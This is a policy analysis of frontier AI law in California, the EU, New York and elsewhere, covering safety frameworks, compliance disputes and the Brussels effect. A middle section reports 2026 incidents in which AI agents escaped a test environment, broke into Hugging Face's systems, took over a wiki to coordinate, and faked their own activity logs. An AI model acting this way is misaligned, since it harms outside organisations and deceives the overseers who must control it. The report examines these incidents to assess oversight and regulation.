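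The consequences of crossing the line also differ between companies. At its higher threshold, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers couldn't misuse or steal the model. It expects this to require roughly the fourth of the security levels that the research organisation RAND has defined for protecting AI models. Anthropic doesn't commit itself to that standard, and plans instead to maintain or extend the protections it already applies to known weapons. OpenAI doesn't set a fixed list of safeguards for each tier, but it undertakes not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level. It doesn't quantify that level, and instead considers the scale and probability of harm and whether its safeguards are sufficient.

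Developers also decide whether a model has reached a threshold, and they are finding this harder. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI has since announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" under its Preparedness Framework. In at least some such cases, OpenAI's policy is to treat the model as having crossed the threshold. This is prudent, but OpenAI chose the policy and can change it.

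### How often the thresholds move

Anthropic issued two new versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2025 and five between February and July 2026. The March 2025 version added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Six weeks later, another version excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its main security standard had to withstand. In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework reached its third version in September 2025, according to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

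Anthropic made its largest change in February 2026. It had previously promised to reduce the risks from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company now makes fewer unconditional promises, though these still include its existing protections against biological and chemical misuse, and presents the stricter measures as recommendations for the whole industry.

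The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) narrowed its list of risks, concentrating on three areas of capability and dropping persuasion. OpenAI argued that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi called that argument "entirely unpersuasive" in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

European rules have partly reversed this change. The Code requires every signatory to assess harmful manipulation, and OpenAI's new legal framework includes it. The Code also requires measurable tiers for this risk, but OpenAI's public document sets none and describes its approach as exploratory. That document is only a summary of what the AI Office receives, so the full version may contain tiers. If it doesn't, the Office will have to decide whether to accept the framework without them.

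### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that it was the first to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework and therefore the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Fortune). It said a model at that level needed safeguards to stop it from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

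OpenAI denied this. It argued that the framework required those safeguards only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, and it believed the model lacked that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It had no definitive test of autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgement. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified its rules before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, another advocacy group, thought the text was unambiguous.

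The California Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the law but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. When Fortune reported the dispute on February 10, no authority had ruled on it.

If the case had gone to court, a judge could have decided what OpenAI's words meant and whether the company had followed them. Ambiguity might not have been a complete defence, because SB 53 excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith but not failures to comply with the framework. The judge could not have asked whether the safeguards were good enough, or whether anyone should sell a model with those abilities. And if OpenAI had written its narrower reading into the framework before the release, the Midas Project would have had very little to complain about. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, made the same point when he said the legal minimum was to "basically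 just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

OpenAI's later legal framework would probably be harder to break. In it, OpenAI warns that its loss-of-control tiers, except those for AI self-improvement, are exploratory and "may evolve substantially".

### Limits that the state sets itself

A legislature can set limits without companies' agreement, and companies cannot revise them. Article 5 of the EU AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans the use of AI throughout the EU for social scoring, for manipulation that is likely to cause significant harm, and for predicting from a person's profile alone that they will commit a crime. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only in narrowly defined cases.

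The law firm Kennedys describes the Act as a system of tiers, from such prohibitions down to light transparency duties. The bans apply to what people do with AI, and general-purpose models have their own chapter of rules. If a model could teach a novice to make a biological weapon, Article 5 wouldn't forbid its release on that ground. Article 55 would require the provider to reduce the risk, but under the Code the provider would decide for itself when it had done enough.

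New York came closest to a state limit on the models themselves. An earlier version of its RAISE Act banned unreasonably risky releases, but lawmakers later dropped that provision. The ban set no numerical limit either, and companies would have argued over what counted as unreasonable. But courts would have made the final decision, and they could have built up a standard case by case, as they do with negligence. Americans for Responsible Innovation valued the provision because it offered this recourse against a company whose own standards were too low.

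CSIS illustrates the gap with Anthropic's Mythos model. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release it publicly because it was so good at finding security flaws, and gave access only to a limited set of vetted organisations. This was consistent with the Seoul pledges, in which companies promised to withhold models that posed unacceptable risks. Caroli and Mehta point out that no authority could have compelled the decision and that another company might have chosen differently. They also report that a federal export order in June blocked non-US citizens' access to the model, so Washington does have some power to restrict a model. But that order was based on users' citizenship and set no risk limit that would apply to other companies.

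### Can flexible thresholds become common ones?

Defenders of this arrangement argue that nobody yet knows enough to write a threshold into law. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, wants "flexible, lightweight requirements that can adapt as consensus best practices emerge". It values the law for preventing companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models improve or competition intensifies. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) also describes SB 53 as a flexible framework that companies can fill in as they establish best practices. Legislators could then compare the published thresholds and turn the best into a common rule.

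Anthropic's early experience supports the first half of the argument. When it reviewed the first year of its policy in 2024, it found that it had run one set of tests three days late and replaced some tests named in the policy. It had also failed to establish a safety buffer that the policy called for, because its methods couldn't predict one with confidence. If a legislature had copied the 2023 policy into a statute, the law would have penalised two minor departures and required a measurement that the company could not make.

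But this argument applies only to tests and safeguards, which do change quickly. The acceptable chance of a mass-casualty attack doesn't change with each new model. A legislature could set a limit on that chance, or give a regulator the power to set one, and still leave developers free to choose how they stay below it, but none of the four has done so.

Someone must also have the authority to turn company thresholds into a common one. In California, the Department of Technology can recommend changes only to the definitions that decide who is covered. Developers must describe how they approach incorporating national and international standards, but they don't have to adopt any particular one, so a common threshold would need a new statute. The EU is better equipped because signatories must keep their frameworks at least "state-of-the-art", and one company's stricter practice could become the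 benchmark for the others. The AI Office could make that comparison because it sees every signatory's unredacted framework.

The companies' record so far is mixed. In July 2025 CSET reported that acceptable risk thresholds were almost universally undefined across the industry. The 2026 documents from OpenAI and Anthropic are more specific, probably in part because of SB 53 and the Code. CSIS cites a rating by SaferAI, an organisation that assesses companies' risk management, in which the best company scored only 34 percent. Anthropic retreated from its unconditional commitment after SB 53 had taken effect, and the law did not prevent it.

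Anthropic's explanation for that retreat is a good reason not to leave thresholds to developers for long. Anthropic argues that if one company paused to add safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It will therefore hold itself to its stricter recommendations if it is clearly in the lead with a highly capable model, or if it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. A rival's published threshold doesn't provide that confidence, since the rival can change it within a month. Anthropic concludes that third parties should decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, and that countries should harmonise the standard of evidence.

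Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that 27 countries and the EU agreed at the summit in May 2024 to set red lines on AI risk. Their statement suggested criteria for assessing a model's risks, such as its capabilities and safeguards, but it lacked specifics, and none of the four laws has set those red lines.

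## How did the laws work when AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026?

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test left their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That spring, OpenAI agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed that their own models had entered outside organisations' systems without permission.

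Legislators wrote the frontier laws partly out of fear of events like these. When OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, SB 53 had been in force for more than six months. The AI Act's duties had applied for almost a year, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for another twelve days. New York's and Illinois's laws still haven't taken effect.

### A break-in below California's threshold

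Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state office that receives SB 53's incident reports, said at an August 10 hearing that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

The statute's definition mostly supports Snow's view. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and nobody has reported any of these from the break-in. A company can therefore lose control of hundreds of agents for days without having to report it to the state.

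Deception of the developer is the exception, since it can be reportable even if nobody comes to harm, and it makes Snow's answer debatable. METR, the evaluator that investigated the break-in with OpenAI's permission, found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their own activity logs. They were taking a test of hacking, not of honesty, so the exclusion for tests designed to provoke deception arguably doesn't apply. (Mission Local's summary extends that exclusion to every kind of incident, but the statute attaches it only to deception.)

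The statute's remaining condition for deception is a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Hundreds of agents cooperating in an attack that nobody had ordered is fair evidence of that risk, but the developer is the first to judge whether the condition is met and has little reason to say so.

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That describes the law fairly, but in this case the AI company's own models were the attackers. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, was more broadly concerned that "it's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

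The New York and Illinois laws would have done no better. Both copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, so their shorter reporting deadline would never have started to run. The shared definition made it easier to comply with all three laws, but it also gave them the same gap.

Scott Wiener, the senator behind SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. He was defending his own work while running for Congress, but the text of the vetoed bill partly supports him. It counted a model acting on its own initiative as a safety incident if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if no harm followed. OpenAI could still have argued that the risk hadn't risen.

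### California sues under older laws

Attorney General Rob Bonta investigated anyway. He already had unusual leverage over OpenAI because he had cleared its 2025 restructuring in return for a binding agreement that included security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which draws on Politico's reporting. On November 16 he sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court.

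The first page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws, but not SB 53. Section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, the state's unfair competition law, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public authorities stop a public nuisance, such as a factory that poisons its neighbours' air. SB 53 could still play a part, since a court can treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful practice under section 17200, but Bonta did not need it to sue.

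He alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while it removed safeguards from experimental models and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. The complaint also describes similar attacks discovered later, including some on foreign government databases that held health information. It accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its internal policies. This allegation resembles a breach of SB 53, which requires a large developer to follow its published framework.

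The older laws, however, offer stronger remedies than SB 53, whose fines are small for a company of OpenAI's size. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press report *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since July. No court has ruled on the allegations.

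According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, presents this response as obstruction of the state's inquiries. Bonta says he doesn't know how many incidents there were, even though he has subpoena power over a company in his own state.

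California therefore acted within four months, which is quick for a case this complex, but it used general business and nuisance law rather than the frontier rules it shares with New York, Illinois and the EU. The suit is good evidence that a government with jurisdiction over a developer can find some way to act, but it does little to show that the converging rules provided it.

### The EU's first use of its powers

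Since August 2, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, seek a model's withdrawal from the market. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, which lists these powers, the Office had said it preferred to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues."

The Office turned to formal requests within about three weeks. On August 24 it sent its first requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, with extra questions about Article 55 for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents such providers in the EU and had found the Office very cooperative until then.

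Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on October 14 that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. On security, the Office asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

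Accounts differ on when OpenAI and Anthropic received their requests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates them to October. But Virkkunen's description of the first requests fits the August round, so October may only be when the public heard about them.

OpenAI also filed an incident report with the Commission about the German wiki. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed this but wouldn't say when the report arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The date matters because Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay. The takeover happened in the spring, and OpenAI confirmed it publicly on September 5. Reuters found that the company's leadership had known for weeks by then.

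No one has explained which duty the report was meant to satisfy. The Code sets its deadlines by type of harm. The agents left about 18,000 posts on the wiki, but they stole nothing and nobody has shown any measurable damage. OpenAI may have been required to report, or it may have thought it wise to do so while the Commission was watching.

By early December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing to do so, possibly that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

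The AI Office has few people for this work. Its unit for evaluating the most advanced models has 36 staff, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. In May, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission that the Office's resources were not keeping pace with its tasks. The Office and its outside evaluators had also struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

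Outside advisers make up for some of this. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford. Thirty-six people can probably assess written answers from a handful of companies, but checking for themselves how each company contains its agents, and repeating that for every new model, would be much more work.

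### Does the AI Act cover a model that nobody has released?

Lawyers dispute whether the Commission has a case. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development work on a model before the provider places it on the market, and both companies' break-ins happened during tests. OpenAI says the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model that it never released. Constantin reports lawyers' view that the exclusion puts such testing outside the Act's reach. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that legal experts were asking in September how far the EU's powers extend.

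People familiar with the Commission's preparations, however, told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 of the Act gives this view some support, since it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. On this reading, a company that sells frontier models in Europe is also responsible for how it develops them.

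The two readings differ on whether the duties apply to the company as a whole or to each model separately. If they apply to each model, a model creates no duties until its release, however dangerous it is inside the laboratory. OpenAI would then have a stronger defence for the research model than for Sol, its flagship at the time, which The Next Web names as one of the two models involved. If Sol was already on the European market, the exclusion for work done before release would not obviously cover it.

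The Act's exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. That phrase refers to trials that a provider plans, so it is a weak basis for a case about agents that escaped.

OpenAI and Anthropic can't ignore the Office while this remains unsettled. Wilson Sonsini warns that failing to answer a request, or answering it inaccurately, may lead to a fine. A fine for the break-ins themselves would be harder to impose, and the companies could challenge it in court.

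If the sceptical lawyers are right, a company could test a dangerous model in private, lose control of it without injuring anyone, and not have to report the incident to either the EU or California. California's SB 53 covers developers from the start of training, but its definition of an incident leaves out most events that hurt nobody. The EU's definition is broader, but the EU may not be able to apply it to an unreleased model.

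### Regulators heard last

No regulator is known to have discovered any of these incidents. OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack days later, from Hugging Face, and outside researchers found the agents on the wiki. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained of the Hugging Face break-in that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". A reporting duty, whichever country imposes it, cannot help much when the developer hasn't noticed the problem.

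The fullest independent account of the Hugging Face attack also depended on OpenAI's consent. The research groups METR and Redwood Research could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that they also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked, which is where a public inquiry would have started.

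The wiki takeover offers the clearest comparison between the laws. The EU and California both list loss of control among the risks they regulate. OpenAI reported the takeover in Brussels, but California's SB 53 didn't cover it. The laws have similar requirements for writing safety frameworks but different ones for reporting incidents to the government. A shared definition of an incident would have closed this gap, and governments could adopt one in a treaty or a less formal agreement.

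The EU's response is the best evidence that domestic rules can stand in for a treaty. The European Commission demanded answers from two American companies and received them, without an agreement with the US government or its help. It can also fine the companies. A treaty that the United States refused to join would not have given the Commission these powers.

### OpenAI asks California to widen the law

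The incidents also changed OpenAI's position on SB 53. The company had opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until Governor Newsom had signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that on August 21 the company asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for compulsory disclosure of such attacks 18 days earlier.

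OpenAI proposed defining an incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition fits the Hugging Face break-in well but would probably exclude the wiki, where the agents stole nothing. OpenAI's leadership knew about the wiki weeks before the public confirmation on September 5, so it may already have known when the company made its proposal.

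Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had criticised OpenAI's conduct over SB 53, still welcomed the central request. He wrote that policymakers are new to the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release, and that it helps to have OpenAI say so.

The request seems to have failed. OpenAI made it in the last days of California's legislative session, and Politico reported that it might be too late. Mission Local's account, written in September after the session ended, describes the same narrow reporting duty and mentions no amendment. Newsom's spokesperson told the site only that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

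## Do companies and governments elsewhere adopt the same rules?

OpenAI and Anthropic have to answer the European Commission's questions because they sell models in Europe. Most governments lack that leverage. Converging laws can substitute for a treaty only if companies follow the European and American rules in countries where those rules aren't law, or if the governments of those countries pass similar rules.

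A rule becomes a de facto standard when people follow it outside the territory where it is law. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, gave the best-known account of how EU rules do this and named it the Brussels effect. A company that sells in the EU must obey EU rules there. If making a laxer version for other markets would cost more than it brings in, the company sells the European version everywhere. Foreign governments then have a reason to copy the rule, because the companies they would regulate already comply with it. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) calls the spread through companies the de facto effect and the spread through governments the de jure effect.

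A company can apply a rule worldwide without approving of it. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, criticise Bradford for reading global compliance as support for European values, when companies such as Meta are just avoiding fines. Whether or not that is fair to Bradford, a company that applies a rule everywhere only because making separate versions of its product costs too much will stop when doing so becomes cheap.

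### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford's theory has five conditions. The jurisdiction needs a large market, the capacity to regulate, and strict rules. The businesses it regulates must be unable to escape the rules by moving, and must find it hard to make different versions of their products for different markets.

The EU's market of about 450 million people is large enough to give AI developers a reason to follow its rules. Mei and Broyde put Europe's share of Meta's revenue at roughly a quarter. Meta sells advertising, so the share may differ for a company that sells access to models. California's influence over developers depends less on customers, since most of the companies operate there.

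Regulatory capacity is more doubtful. The EU fined Meta €1.2 billion under its data protection law in 2023, so companies take its threats seriously. But the EU's AI Office is short of staff, and California's fines are small.

Siegmann and Anderljung point out that a rule no stricter than everyone else's cannot change anything abroad. This is a problem for the frontier laws, because legislators mostly wrote down what the leading developers were already doing. If OpenAI applies its safety framework to a model it sells in Brazil, EU and California law may have had little to do with it. Better evidence comes from areas where the EU requires more, such as harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from its own policy. What OpenAI learns about a model's ability to manipulate Europeans will also apply to the model's other users.

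Companies can't easily escape a rule about what they may sell to Europe's consumers, because those consumers stay in Europe, whereas a bank can move money to a country with lax rules. The AI Act likewise applies based on where the customer is. It is much less able to regulate what happens inside a laboratory, since lawyers dispute whether it covers a model before release.

### A model is trained once

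Most of the disagreement is about whether AI companies can follow different rules in different markets. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) sets out both sides. Christoph (2026) argues that data protection rules spread because companies that had rebuilt their data storage and processing systems had no reason to keep weaker ones running elsewhere. In Christoph's view, an AI company can instead sell the same model everywhere and vary only the paperwork, with full risk assessments for European customers and minimal disclosures for the rest. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself, and that customising a model for each market would cost so much that the Code becomes the global baseline for the companies that signed it.

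They are partly talking about different duties, and Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, whose developers may eventually have to change the model to comply. It helps to look at what each duty applies to.

| Duty | What it attaches to | What it does for people elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous capabilities | The trained model | The result holds wherever the company sells the model |
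| Protect the weights from theft | The weights | Protects them too, since a thief could run the model anywhere |
| Publish a safety framework | A public document | They can read it, but their governments can't enforce it |
| File confidential risk reports and incident reports | One regulator | Their governments receive nothing |
| Filter dangerous requests | Software that runs alongside the model | The company could change the settings by country |
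| Withhold or restrict a model | Its release | The company can still sell it to them |

Duties about training and testing have effects beyond the jurisdiction that imposes them because developers train a frontier model once, at great expense, and don't train a separate one for Europe. If a company tests its model for help with biological weapons to satisfy the EU's AI Office, the results also apply to the model its customers use in Indonesia. Published documents also reach other countries because anyone can read them.

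Christoph is right about the filings, though. California's law gave the state no right to the report that OpenAI sent Brussels about the German wiki.

Companies are less certain to apply the same filters everywhere. Filters slow the model down or annoy its users, so a company has a motive to relax them where the law allows. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), many users had complained that the filters on its Fable 5 model were too broad. The motive is probably weakest for filters on biological weapons, because an attack could harm people and lead to lawsuits in any country.

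### What a company would choose

Some illustrative figures make the choice clearer. Suppose a developer has a turnover of $20 billion a year. Before any compliance costs, it makes a profit of $1 billion in the EU and $5 billion elsewhere. Meeting an EU rule costs it $60 million a year, and running a separate version for the rest of the world would cost another $40 million. The table gives the yearly cost of each option for a rule that only requires testing and documents, and for a rule that makes the product worse and so drives away 2% of the profit wherever the company applies it. (The loss inside the EU is the same for both of the options that keep the company there, so the table leaves it out.)

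| | Testing and documents | Rule that makes the product worse |
|---|---|---|
| One global practice | $60 million | $60 million + $100 million = $160 million |
| Two versions | $60 million + $40 million = $100 million | $100 million |
| Leaving the EU | $1 billion | $1 billion |

The company applies the testing rule everywhere but the other rule only in Europe. A second version costs $40 million, or 0.8% of the company's $5 billion profit outside Europe. The company will therefore limit a rule to Europe if applying it elsewhere would cost more than 0.8% of its profit there.

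Leaving Europe is a very bad option for this company, but a sensible one for a developer that gives its models away and makes $5 million a year there, because $60 million of compliance work would cost twelve times its annual European earnings. Such a developer might also just ignore the rule.

A company that doesn't know what the law requires can also wait. The AI Act's maximum fine, 3% of turnover, would be $600 million for this company. If its lawyers put the chance of that fine at 10%, releasing a model at once has an expected cost of $60 million. Suppose instead that the company holds the model back from Europe for 71 days, and its European profit falls by a fifth during the delay because some customers won't accept the old model. That costs about $39 million, so waiting is cheaper.

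### Models that reached Europe late

Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took 71 days longer to reach the company's web app in the EU, according to the data behind GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*. The paper covers 375 large language models. Companies delayed 11% of them in the EU or never released them there, compared with 7% in the UK (Figueiredo 2026, *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*). Regulation was the primary cause in 56 of the 68 cases. Meta delayed or withheld the largest share of its releases in the EU, at 26%.

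The delays were mostly due to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. The British figure supports this, because the UK never had an AI Act but kept its version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. But the AI Act has had little time to cause delays, since the Commission gained the power to fine model providers only this August.

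Other European laws have the same effect. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, when it held back its Apple Intelligence features for phones and computers, though the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) found the connection unclear.

These delays count against the strong version of the Brussels effect, since they show that companies are willing to treat Europe as a separate market. But the delays seem to have stopped, at least for public releases. GovAI found none in the first five months of 2026, and suggests this is because companies' compliance departments have matured or regulators have clarified the data protection rules. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, still wants EU and British policymakers to treat delayed access as a drawback when they write AI rules, according to Euronews (2026).

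### The American order of June 2026

Europeans lost access to frontier models in 2026 for reasons that originated in the United States. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* linked the EU's exclusion from Anthropic's restricted Mythos model to White House concerns about sharing it more widely. OpenAI had shared its own cybersecurity model with EU authorities days earlier.

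On June 12 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or its publicly released sister model, Fable 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Officials believed that someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had turned up only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

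The legal basis for the export controls was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had never treated a model as controlled technology and had for years advised companies that remote use of software isn't an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans. On June 26 the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the order on Mythos 5. The department lifted all the controls on June 30, and users regained access to both models the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). At launch, the successor to Mythos 5 was available only to a set of US organisations, according to the technology site tbreak.

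Release rules usually affect only the country that makes them, because a company can separate its customers by country. This US order separated them by nationality, which Anthropic couldn't do, so a rule about foreigners led to a 19-day worldwide shutdown. This is an example of Bradford's fifth condition, non-divisibility, arising from a US rule instead of an EU one.

The US restrictions on Anthropic were a poor way to set a common standard. The government acted against one company, published no criteria that other developers could follow, and reversed itself in under three weeks. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that nobody outside knew what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the government. In the same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers because the US government had asked it to. GovAI now thinks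 that American national security concerns may be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation. Other governments concluded that they needed their own AI, as Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026) describes.

### How the 2022 forecast held up

Two years before the AI Act became law, Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively predicted that parts of it would have both a de facto and a de jure effect. They expected the de facto effect to be strongest for systems the Act calls high-risk, such as AI in medical devices or software that manages workers, which the Commission's proposal would have subjected to new checks. Foundation models, as general-purpose models were then usually called, weren't in the high-risk class, but Siegmann and Anderljung thought these models might be affected too and that the EU might add rules for them. By contrast,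 Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* predicted only a limited Brussels effect.

The EU did add those rules. The main prediction, about high-risk systems, is still hard to judge because the EU has repeatedly delayed implementing the Act.

They were mostly right about the United States. They thought it was unlikely to pass stricter laws than the EU, and apart from Illinois's yearly audit, it hasn't. They also said Californian AI rules might shape federal ones, which they called a "California Effect". New York and Illinois have since copied California, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center describes the federal bill that two members of Congress drafted in June as an attempt to make the states' approach national. But they rated a "Washington Effect" unlikely because they were thinking of legislation and didn't foresee an export order.

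The de jure forecast, that the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements had a significant chance of becoming the international gold standard, has done worst. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks. Peru has passed two AI laws that resemble the European one, but analysts doubt that it has the means to enforce them. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) offers a more favorable interpretation, in which the AI Act is one of several approaches and governments learn from one another's. That may describe events better, but it means giving up the idea that everyone will end up with the same rules.

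### Twenty governments without a frontier developer

CEPA's count covers laws modelled on the AI Act. Schwab and colleagues looked more broadly at what governments have put in place for general-purpose AI, whatever they modelled it on. They chose twenty jurisdictions where no company has trained a model above California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The list includes the EU, the UK, Japan, South Korea, India, Brazil and Kenya. It counts France and Germany separately from the EU and leaves out the United States and China.

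Five researchers read the original laws, guidance, strategies and bills between June 8 and July 30, 2026. They recorded every provision on general-purpose AI in four areas: risk assessment, testing, prohibitions (with related monitoring) and serious incident reporting. When they completed a search and found nothing, they recorded that as a result. Outside experts checked the findings for each country.

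The study found 382 provisions in 101 documents, and sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas. Only 85 of the provisions, or 22%, are binding and in force. The EU accounts for 26 of those and Brazil for 18, while ten jurisdictions have none.

The numbers are much smaller for model developers. Only the EU and South Korea impose binding, economy-wide duties on them to assess risk. The study is inconsistent on testing. According to its abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU obliges a developer to evaluate its model, but a later section counts Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as such an obligation. No government in the sample outside the EU can penalise a developer for failing to report a serious incident.

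The study bases its categories partly on the AI Act and acknowledges that this raises Europe's score. It also chose jurisdictions for variety rather than at random, and recorded what documents require, not what happens in practice. These choices don't seem to explain the gap between two regimes and the guidance in eighteen others, though France and Germany get the EU's law automatically.

Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would put duties on developers, but none has passed. Brazil's dates from 2023. Two Chilean experts told the researchers that they did not expect Chile's bill to advance in its present form. One of them said the government's latest text was closely modelled on the AI Act, and recalled that universities, companies and civil society had all opposed it at the hearings.

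Siegmann and Anderljung were right that other governments would find the Act's high-risk category attractive, and drafters elsewhere have borrowed it. But nobody in the sample has adopted by name the Act's class of general-purpose models, which is the part that matters for frontier AI.

An expert who reviewed the findings on Switzerland attributed its lack of legislation to reliance on the EU's AI Act, which also covers companies outside the EU. Siegmann and Anderljung had expected the opposite, that governments would find it easier to pass the same rules once companies followed them everywhere. But a government can also conclude that the EU's law makes its own unnecessary. The Swiss then benefit from whatever safety comes from testing the model, but the AI Act gives their government no power to question the developer.

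### South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom

South Korea's rules come closest to those of the EU and the American states. Its AI Framework Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to assess and manage risk, and a decree under the act sets the same compute threshold as the American states, 10^26 FLOP. The duties apply only if the model is also state of the art and capable of severe harm. The act names none of the catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons or loss of control, and creates no channel for reporting incidents. At the time of the research, the government was consulting on a notice that might fill part of that gap.

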